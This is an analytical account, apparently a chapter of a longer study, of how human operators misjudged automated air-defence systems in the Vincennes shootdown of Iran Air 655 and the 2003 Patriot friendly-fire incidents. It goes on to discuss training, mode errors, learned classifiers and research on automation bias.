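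The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's computer tapes, which had recorded the aircraft's position and many of the operators' actions. He showed that what the crew believed often differed from what the ship's sensors had measured.

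The ship was already fighting when the airliner took off. Iranian gunboats had fired on its helicopter, and at 06:43 GMT *Vincennes* and another American warship opened fire on them. The crew also had reasons to expect an attack from the air. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, both a military and a civil airport, and American intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

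The distances and altitudes below come from the tapes and from radio warnings that matched them.

| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude in feet | Aboard *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects the aircraft, and the computer numbers it 4474 |
| 06:48 | 44 | Over 2,000 | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule, and the track number changes to 4131 |
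| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a possible F-14, a gun jams, and the ship turns sharply |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire, and the crew repeats its warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | An operator starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
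| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05, and the missiles launch 17 seconds later |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit |

The aircraft climbed throughout its flight. It stayed inside its assigned air corridor and sent the civil transponder code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit. At about 06:54 its pilot made a routine position report to air traffic control.

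### How an airliner became an F-14

The flight left 27 minutes late, and the supervisor who looked it up in the schedule did not identify the track as an airliner, though the schedule should have been a strong clue. Standing orders told crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had a suspicious label before anyone made a mistake.

The supervisor then reported a reply in Mode II, a military form of IFF, with the code 1100. American intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. The airliner had no Mode II equipment, and the main Aegis system recorded only its civil code. The Mode II reply had appeared on a separate IFF display.

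According to Fogarty, the supervisor had selected the aircraft over Bandar Abbas and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the airliner, but the area that the IFF display was querying stayed over the airport until an operator moved it by hand. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals a long way that day, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Nobody could confirm this, but it would explain how an operator could see a real signal and attach it to the wrong aircraft.

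After the F-14 report spread, an operator added the label to the large display, and people interpreted other evidence to fit it. The corridor was 20 nautical miles wide, but the screen showed it as a single, slightly misplaced line. The airliner was a little over three nautical miles from the true centre, which Rogers considered suspicious because other airliners had usually stayed very close to the centreline. The aircraft also seemed to be heading straight for the ship, but *Vincennes* had moved to within a nautical mile of the centreline during the gunfight, so any airliner on that route would have seemed to be heading for it.

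One officer told Rogers that the track might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. No one else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

### The unanswered warnings

The Navy sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international civil one. The crew treated the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility, but it was weak evidence. The Navy had told ships in a briefing that airliners would not answer on the military frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency either, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two air traffic control centres.

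Even a pilot who heard the warnings might not have known that they were meant for him. Most addressed an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft, or an Iranian fighter, and gave its course and speed. No warning from *Vincennes* mentioned the civil code that the ship was receiving. The last warning on the civil frequency mentioned the code, but it came from another American ship, USS *Sides*, less than a minute before Rogers turned the key.

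Navy orders also allowed a ship to warn an aircraft by locking a fire control radar onto it, which a fighter pilot would normally recognise as a threat. Rogers ordered this when the aircraft was about 20 nautical miles away, but the tapes show that a minute later the operators had still not completed the necessary steps. The pilot would probably not have noticed anyway, because airliners do not usually carry equipment to detect such a radar. The crew nevertheless counted the lack of reaction against the aircraft.

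The crew's recent experience probably made this error easier. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew used to this pattern would expect a challenged aircraft to be military. Yet more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week, so an airliner on that route was still ordinary.

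### The reported descent

The report that the aircraft was diving is the hardest error to explain. According to the US Department of Defense investigation, Rogers received correct altitudes until about 06:53:45. The tactical information coordinator, who was calling out the aircraft's movements, then began to report that it was descending, although his console must have shown it climbing. Three other people supported his account, but the investigation could not establish that they had reached that conclusion independently.

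One explanation involves the changed track number. *Sides* had given the airliner the number 4131 and shared it over a data link, and *Vincennes* adopted it. At 06:51 a British warship, HMS *Manchester*, used the airliner's old number, 4474, for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, at least 100 miles away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked for an update on 4474, and someone told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the strike aircraft but not the airliner.

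The tapes partly support this account. At 06:52 an operator on *Vincennes* selected 4474 for five seconds, when it was flying at 448 knots. The ship's report afterwards gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, but the tapes show about 385. But 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, apparently before the main reports of a descent began. The mix-up may therefore explain the wrong speed better than it explains the repeated altitude reports.

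Fogarty concluded that no confusion of tracks had occurred on the data link, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This does not rule out that someone asked about 4474. Fogarty suggested instead that the coordinator had confused distance with altitude, or had called out distances that others took for altitudes. The numbers were easy to confuse because at 06:54 the aircraft was 12 nautical miles away and just over 12,000 feet up, and its distance was falling as its altitude rose.

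Some witnesses may also have mixed up the order of events. One air controller remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it. He may have remembered a real descent that the shootdown had caused.

It is also unclear how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft could still have attacked from its real altitude and Rogers had many other reasons to think it hostile. Rogers said it was one piece of information among many. Before anyone made the main descent reports, he had already announced that he intended to fire, but he had also let the aircraft pass the distance he had set. A report that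 the aircraft was climbing might have made him wait longer.

### A different judgement aboard USS Sides

*Sides* was about 18 nautical miles away and could see the same aircraft. The ship's captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. According to a U.S. Naval Institute case study, he thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Some of his crew recognised it as a regular airline service, and one observer remembered people shouting that it was a commercial aircraft. The officer directing the ship's weapons did not recall hearing their assessment.

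Accounts differ on what Carlson concluded. The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that he assessed the aircraft as an airliner. The corresponding testimony in the 1988 investigation is only that the aircraft was no threat to *Sides*, because F-14s had little ability to attack ships, this one was emitting no radar signals, and earlier flights had caused no trouble. An officer could conclude this and still believe the aircraft was a fighter.

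Carlson did not send his assessment to *Vincennes*. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that the ship's Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his own. The assumption was reasonable, and the Aegis data was accurate, but that did not ensure that the people on *Vincennes* were reading it correctly.

The comparison shows that a crew could look at the available data without concluding that the aircraft was an attacking fighter. It is not a controlled experiment, though, because the aircraft was flying straight towards *Vincennes* but across the path of *Sides*, and only *Vincennes* was in a gunfight. The crew of *Sides* was calmer and in a safer position, so it could more easily consider an innocent explanation.

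### What caused the crew to lose awareness

The Vincennes case is weak evidence that people trust machines too much, although it is sometimes used as an example. The crew believed each other's reports over the computer's measurements. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, but it was not designed to identify types of aircraft. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from the ship's command system. Carlson, who was on another ship, deferred to the Aegis radar, and his case is a better example of excessive trust.

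The crew had been fighting for several minutes, and Rogers made the decision and turned the key himself, so the case does not show the effects of a long, quiet watch or of passive supervision either. Activity alone therefore does not keep people aware, especially when they are busy with something else. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on others to tell him what was happening in the air.

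The evidence about displays is much stronger. The four large screens in the control room could not show altitude in real time. To check whether the aircraft was climbing, an officer had to read the figures on a small console display and compare them with an earlier reading. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the figures in front of him, but he was also the main person speaking to headquarters by radio, and he accepted what the coordinator told him.

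Stress probably made these weaknesses worse. When the gun jammed, the ship made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots to bring another gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Crew members talked over each other on an overloaded internal circuit. In the last minute, the officer assigning weapons repeatedly pressed buttons in an order the system would not accept. According to the US Department of Defense, Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

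Fogarty also consulted Navy medical specialists on combat stress. Based on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which the specialists called "scenario fulfillment". This explanation fits the errors well, since almost all of them made the aircraft look more dangerous. But the specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and one event is not enough to determine how much of the error came from expectation, stress or simple misreading.

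The record is also incomplete. The system did not save what Rogers and his closest advisers did at their consoles, so no one knows which readings they looked at, and investigators did not have the airliner's flight recorders. The investigators belonged to the same armed forces as the crew. They concluded that nobody had been negligent and that Iran shared the responsibility.

Aegis may have "functioned as designed", as the investigators concluded, but the design could still have been poor for this situation. Crowe agreed that the system had worked, but recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had announced display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The Navy later funded research into decisions under stress. Crowe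 also pointed out that a captain in battle cannot double-check every report he receives, though Rogers could have checked this one at a glance if the screen had shown an altitude trend.

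## Functional understanding: knowing how the machine decides

Aboard *Vincennes* the computer measured the airliner correctly and the crew misread it. Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot's software showed missiles where there were none. The crews believed it, and their missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft. Because the symbols on the screen were wrong, reading them more carefully would not have been enough. To doubt them, the crews needed to know how the software chose its labels and when it was likely to get them wrong.

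When a missile symbol appears, an operator with this functional understanding can answer four questions:

- Which features of the track led the computer to call it a missile?
- What else does the computer mistake for a missile, and how often?
- What mode is the system in, both at this console and at the others connected to it?
- What will the system do in response to the next command?

An operator can know every procedure and still be unable to answer any of these questions. Procedures cover querying IFF, reporting to battalion headquarters and checking the launchers, but not how far to trust the symbol.

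In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) explain the difference through mental models, which are people's internal pictures of how a system fits together. People with a good model can predict the effects of their actions, while those without one do as they were taught without knowing why, and manage until something unexpected happens. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could pass the Army's standard for each separate task and still have no idea how to fight an air battle.

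### Brittle rules

Hawley calls Patriot's engagement rules brittle because they handle unusual cases badly. The exact rules are secret, but the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British summary of the first shootdown, gives their general form. Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply.

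Anti-radiation missiles home in on a radar's signal. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the computer labels an object as one if it is fast, is descending towards the battery and does not answer IFF. This rule will catch many real missiles, since they have to fly towards the radar to hit it. But a jet landing at a nearby airfield is also fast and descending towards the battery. Only the IFF reply separates the two, so if the jet's transponder fails, the computer labels the jet a missile. The rule takes no account of the airfield, and the symbol looks the same as it would for a real missile.

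Tighter criteria would spare more aircraft but might miss an unfamiliar missile, while looser ones would do the reverse. The right balance depends on which missiles the enemy has and how many friendly aircraft are flying. Both differ from war to war, but engineers may have written the criteria years before.

In 2003, friendly aircraft so outnumbered Iraqi missiles that even a very low error rate could have produced almost as many false missiles as real ones. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles with some 41,000 coalition sorties over the same 30 days. If batteries had misclassified just one flight in 5,000 as a missile, there would have been about eight false missiles. A crew that fired at every missile symbol would then have been wrong nearly half the time, even though the software classified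 99.98% of flights correctly.

Nobody has published the real error rate. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) reported that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared, which would mean that most missile symbols were false. Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion before and during the invasion, saw false tracks himself but relied largely on unnamed sources for the total and for his account of the shootdowns.

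Counts of Patriot's engagements also differ. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) gives the clearest count, with 11 engagements by American units. Nine were against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so friendly aircraft were 18% of the targets. The Defense Science Board lists three friendly-fire incidents because it includes an American aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* mentions six more Iraqi missiles that Patriot crews did not engage because of where they were going to land.

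### The Tornado

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, which British documents record as 22 March. The Tornado had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator were both killed.

The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence, a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They queried the track by IFF and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

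The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. The ground crew had tested it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission.

The battery could query in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely. But if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

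Two facts about the software would have given the crew a reason to wait. First, the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types available around the world. The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Second, the label depended on how the aircraft was flying at that moment. The board judged that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

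A crew that knew both facts would have had a better idea of the chance that the target was friendly, and could have treated the first label as provisional. Waiting would still have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the battery's own radar. The crew's training instead taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms.

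The two governments described the cause differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports U.S. Central Command's conclusion that the aircraft's transponder had failed and that this led Patriot to misidentify it. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, and five of the others concerned Patriot, its crew or its rules. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules of engagement had not been robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF.

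### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, Patriot units left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. The second shootdown happened under this arrangement.

The victim was Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. PBS (2003) quoted a Central Command statement that put the loss at 11:45 p.m. Iraqi time on 2 April, while Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003* gives 00:45 on 3 April. The difference is exactly an hour, so one source may have allowed for summer time.

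Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months later. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that one Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command post, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. Each report made the other units more confident. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles.

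Hawley describes the last step differently, saying that the tactical director at the command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became ready. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. Riggs's sources also described an order to bring the launchers up, followed by an automatic launch. The summary may have called this an order to launch because it caused a launch.

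The accounts also differ about the track. According to the summary, the crews mistook the aircraft for a missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007 and 2011. In 2017, however, he wrote that the track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference between radars, and that there was nothing at that position. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile with its own radar seeker. In Hawley's 2017 account, it flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its seeker and found White's aircraft instead. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators may never have had the evidence to settle the question.

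The knowledge that could have saved White depends on what the track was. Riggs's sources said that an operator could have opened a display of the track's flight data and seen whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone did. This check would have worked if the track was White's F/A-18. If it was a false track created by interference, its speed might have looked right for a missile.

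Knowing about false tracks in general would not have been enough either. The battalion had seen them for weeks in Kuwait. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at soldiers not to shoot, and the soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18. But the track on 2 April looked different from the earlier false ones. Several batteries were tracking it, and it had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on the battery. The crew knew that the system sometimes made mistakes, but they had no reliable way to recognise this one in the seconds available.

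### Confusion about modes

The batteries were in automatic mode, which is the one fact that bears on the launch in either version of the track. Whether Patriot fired depended on two settings, the mode and the launcher status, and the director was changing only one of them.

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator approves |
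| Automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

With the launchers on standby, nothing launches in either mode, so the two look the same. Standby had been a safeguard since the Tornado, but it also hid the most important consequence of automatic mode, which was that the director's order was the last decision anyone had to make before the launch. A director who had the semi-automatic row in mind would expect one more decision after giving the order.

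Psychologists call this a mode error, in which a person gives a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Pilots make them too. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which the same figures meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. Sarter and Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that extra modes give operators more to keep track of, and that displays often do too little to help.

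The Patriot director had a harder task than a pilot in one respect, because the setting that mattered was at the batteries and not at his own console. If he had remembered that setting, he could have kept the launchers on standby while someone checked the track, or told the batteries to leave automatic mode first. He would then have had the further decision he thought he had, but he might still have ordered the shot, because by then three groups of people believed that a missile was seconds from hitting American soldiers. An Army board later recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch.

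### What the crews had learned

The inquiries agreed that training had contributed, but they described its quality differently. The Ministry of Defence described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. The US Army's board of inquiry, quoted by Hawley and colleagues, complained of crews "trained to such a limited standard" that the system was too lethal for them. These accounts are compatible because the crews had met the Army's standard, which was too low.

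The Army's board also criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement. Drills suit tasks like setting up a launcher, where the steps always come in the same order, but in an air battle the right next step depends on what the track turns out to be. A crew that has only practised the drill learns to respond to the missile symbol, so if the symbol is wrong, the response will be wrong too. When the software's rules fail in an unusual case, the crew that is supposed to catch the error also fails. Hawley therefore describes such crews as brittle in the same way as the software.

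Hawley and colleagues compared how long different organisations took to qualify people for similar work. The American figures are estimates based on conversations with people who knew the training.

| Job | Time to qualify | How trainees spend it |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months | Four months of courses, then as little as four months in a unit |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as four months in a unit |
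| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with service in a unit, including long simulator practice |
| US air traffic controller for en route flights | 28 to 40 months | Four months at an academy, then two to three years under supervision at a control centre |

The comparison shows that the US Army was unusual, but it can't show that longer training would have prevented the shootdowns, because Israel's Patriot crews did not face the same conditions in 2003. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that either benchmark is the right length. They also cite a rough rule from general research on expertise that becoming an entry-level expert in any complex activity takes about 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work.

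More time would help only if crews spent it on the right things. Automated systems filter information before it reaches the screen, so a new operator may never see the raw signs that distinguish an aircraft from a missile. Hawley and colleagues take this argument from the psychologist Gary Klein, who also argues that people given finished answers by a machine become reluctant to look for answers themselves. There was a more basic obstacle in Kuwait, where Riggs heard Raytheon's trainer explain that he could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for practice.

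Operators were also short of experience. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley described constant turnover in Patriot units, some of it due to the wars but much of it routine.

Hawley therefore concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. A supervisor reduces the number of wrong engagements only by catching some of the machine's errors. A crew that cannot recognise those errors catches none, so the system shoots at the same targets it would have with no one at the console. The same is true in semi-automatic mode if the crew approves everything the computer proposes.

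The claim is right about the machine's errors but leaves out the crew's. Without the director's order, the launchers would have stayed on standby and the F/A-18 would have flown home. A poorly trained crew can therefore do worse than full automation. It can also do better for reasons unrelated to skill, for example if fear of another accident stops it from firing at all. Hawley does not believe that training fully solves the problem, and he wrote in 2017 that he was no longer sure what training would be adequate for supervising such a system.

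### Design, data links and knowledge

The same evidence can be read as showing that the operators' knowledge hardly mattered. The British board was confident that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the Tornado's classification as a missile and the launch. It said only that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to identify the aircraft as friendly. The Defense Science Board listed the poor performance of Mode 4 first among the shortfalls it identified, and noted that training exercises had already exposed it. The second shortfall was the lack of working data links between Patriot, AWACS and Aegis, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Operators appeared only under the third, a mainly automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace full of friendly aircraft.

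Hawley's own team partly agreed. It traced the crews' failings to decisions that software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and was careful not to put too much blame on the soldiers.

This reading is mostly convincing for the Tornado. Working IFF or tighter criteria would have saved the aircraft whatever the crew knew, while better knowledge would only have given them a reason to hesitate. But in the F/A-18 case the units were connected, and the connection made the error worse. Two matching reports are strong evidence only if the observers could not easily have made the same mistake for the same reason. If one source of interference affected both radars, or if the first report influenced how the second crew read its screen, the agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared. A crew would need to know how the system combines tracks from several radars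 to judge this, so better links increase the need for functional understanding.

Two incidents Riggs describes suggest that operators' knowledge could change the outcome with the same equipment. On the night White died, operators at another battery about 100 miles to the south saw the track of the second F/A-18 in the pair change to a ballistic missile on their screen. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the crew that had unknowingly killed White lost contact with the command post and then saw 15 missiles on their screen at once. They had the authority to shoot, but no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed that these tracks were friendly aircraft.

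Neither incident is a clean test, because the southern battery was further back and had more time, and the other crew had just learned that it had killed an American pilot. Both accounts come from unnamed sources. Still, the second crew, with no data link and the same faulty software, made the right decision because it now knew what the software could do.

Functional understanding also depends partly on whether an organisation collects reports of errors from one unit and explains them to the rest. An internal Army report stated that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. Nobody told the Patriot units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines, although the report said that sharing this information could have minimised the problem.

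How much of this knowledge an operator needs at the moment of firing depends on the system's design. If Patriot had required confirmation before a newly readied launcher fired in automatic mode, the director could have forgotten which mode the system was in without anyone dying. Designers can remove a known flaw like this one, but the crew's understanding is the remaining protection against errors the designers have not foreseen.

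### Classifiers that learn their own criteria

Patriot's criteria in 2003 were hidden from most of its operators, but they existed in readable form. The British board learned what they were, judged them too broad and said what they should have been based on. A learned classifier has no readable list of criteria. Engineers give a computer many recorded tracks with the correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts thousands or millions of numerical weights until the program's answers match the labels. Together, the weights determine what the program classifies as a missile, and usually no single weight corresponds to speed, height or a missing IFF reply.

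The program can also learn an unintended rule from its training data. In *Discovering and Explaining the Noncausality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues studied neural networks that identify military vehicles in radar images. The networks scored very well on a standard set of test images, but partly by using the ground around each vehicle. In both the training and test images, the background happened to differ with the type of vehicle, so the test could not expose this reliance on the background.

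An air defence classifier could go wrong in the same way. If every friendly aircraft in its training data answered IFF, it might learn to treat a missing reply as decisive evidence that an aircraft was not friendly, and repeat the Tornado error even though no engineer had written that rule. After a shootdown, investigators would have to infer the rule, for instance by altering the recorded track a little at a time to see when the classification changed.

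Researchers are trying to read a neural network's decision criteria from its weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and concludes that many problems must be solved before it can deliver most of the practical benefits people hope for. The review focuses mainly on large general-purpose models. A radar classifier can be far smaller, which makes it easier to study, but its criteria may still be too complex to teach a crew.

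Simpler tools highlight the parts of the input that seem to have influenced an answer, and a console could show these highlights next to the missile symbol. Such displays can mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, which destroyed everything the classifiers had learned. Some popular tools still produced much the same highlights. An operator relying on one of these tools would see a reasonable-looking explanation that had little to do with how the machine decided.

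Machine learning mainly affects the first of the four questions an operator should be able to answer, about which features produced the label. If engineers test the classifier widely enough, they can answer the second, about typical errors. They can tell crews how often it confuses a certain kind of aircraft with a missile, even if they can't say why. But testing covers only the conditions that the testers thought of, and retraining the classifier on new data can change its errors, so crews would have to learn them again after each update. Machine learning doesn't change the questions about modes and commands. Whether the tactical director knew what "ready" meant in automatic mode did not depend on how transparent the classifier was.

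A learned classifier may also make fewer mistakes than written rules, because it can combine many weak signs that no engineer would have thought to list. An army would then have to decide whether fewer mistakes are worth having mistakes its crews can't anticipate. Engineers can make this trade-off less severe by keeping a separate check that people can read, such as whether the object is moving faster than any aircraft can fly.

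Bode and Watts want international law to require functional understanding as a firm limit on weapons development. Current methods probably cannot meet this requirement for a learned classifier if operators must know the reasons for each label. Thorough testing might be enough if they need to know only when the classifier tends to fail, but that knowledge would have helped least with the track that led to White's death, which was unlike any false track that those who fired on him had seen.

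## Trust: when operators accept or reject what the machine says

An operator who knows that a system sometimes makes mistakes still has to decide, for each track, whether to accept the computer's label or question it. The operator can't tell from this knowledge alone whether the system is making a mistake now, and either choice can kill people.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, without the checks that the evidence warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong prompt, for instance by firing at a target that the system has labelled a missile but that is flying at the speed of an airliner. In an error of omission, the operator misses something, such as a real missile, because the machine gave no alert.

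Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking a system too rarely because it has always worked. The term describes how people monitor a system, whereas automation bias describes what they decide, but an operator who has stopped checking will also tend to make errors of omission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

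Under-trust is the opposite problem, in which people reject or ignore a machine that is right. Researchers who study decision software call it algorithm aversion. The crew of *Vincennes* came close to it when they believed each other instead of the computer. But distrust is sometimes justified. The Patriot crew that held fire on 15 missile symbols in 2003 seems to have been right, although holding fire would have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

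An operator's trust should match how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand, which can be very different from its average reliability. Raising or lowering trust is therefore not a sensible goal in itself.

### When half of the hostile labels are wrong

Suppose a battery tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones during a campaign. The numbers are invented, but friendly aircraft vastly outnumber real threats, as they did over Iraq in 2003. The computer labels 99% of the hostile aircraft as hostile, but also 0.1% of the friendly ones. On average, it will give the hostile label to 9.9 hostile aircraft and 10 friendly ones, so about half of its hostile labels will be wrong.

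A crew that has watched the system get thousands of tracks right has good reason to trust it in general. The danger is that they will trust a hostile label just as much, when in this example it is no more likely to be right than wrong.

What happens next depends on which labels the operator rejects. If *f* is the share of false alarms that the operator rejects and *t* is the share of true alarms, then:

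- friendly aircraft shot down = 10 × (1 − *f*)
- attackers that get through = 0.1 + 9.9 × *t*

The 0.1 represents the attackers that the computer never labels. The formulas assume that nobody else notices them and that the battery destroys everything it fires at.

| False alarms rejected | True alarms rejected | Friendly aircraft shot down | Attackers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 0.1 |
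| 50% | 50% | 5 | 5.1 |
| All | All | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 1.1 |

In the first three rows, the operator cannot tell true alarms from false ones, so rejecting more alarms saves friendly aircraft only by letting through almost exactly as many attackers. The results in the last two rows are better because the operator rejects false alarms more often than true ones. This requires information that the computer did not use to produce the label, such as a flight plan or a call to the carrier.

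Whether to fire depends on how many people could die as well as on the odds that a track is hostile. One missile could kill hundreds of people on a ship, while a fighter carries one or two, so a captain might reasonably fire at a track that is as likely to be friendly as hostile. Firing at the same odds would be much harder to justify if the friendly aircraft could be an airliner.

The odds that an alarm is true can also change within hours, even if the computer does not. With only 100 friendly aircraft flying instead of 10,000, the computer would produce one false alarm for every 99 true ones, and the crew should nearly always believe it. With 10,000 friendly aircraft flying and an IFF fault that raised the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, about 91% of the hostile labels would be wrong. The symbols on the screen would look the same in both cases, so operators can adjust only if someone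 tells them how many friendly aircraft are flying and which equipment is faulty.

Real errors are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. A software fault or a badly drawn corridor can cause several false alarms in one evening after months without any.

### Following a wrong prompt

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people with a computer aid make errors they would not make without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in more detail. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

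Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students working without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though a gauge or the map contradicted it. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and almost a quarter always did.

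The students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the real figure was 94%. They underrated its reliability but still followed its wrong instructions. Asking operators whether they trust a system may therefore reveal little about what they will do when it is wrong.

However, the aid helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it, because it prompted them about many ordinary events that they would otherwise have got wrong. The unaided group did better only on the events where the aid failed, which is the result the published summary emphasises. Whether such an aid is worth having in air defence depends on the consequences of each error, since a few more correct responses to routine tracks would not make up for shooting down an airliner.

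The experiment also doesn't show why students followed the wrong instructions. Some may have seen the gauge and discounted it, while others may never have looked at it. They were busy with the joystick task, so reading a prompt was easier than checking four gauges.

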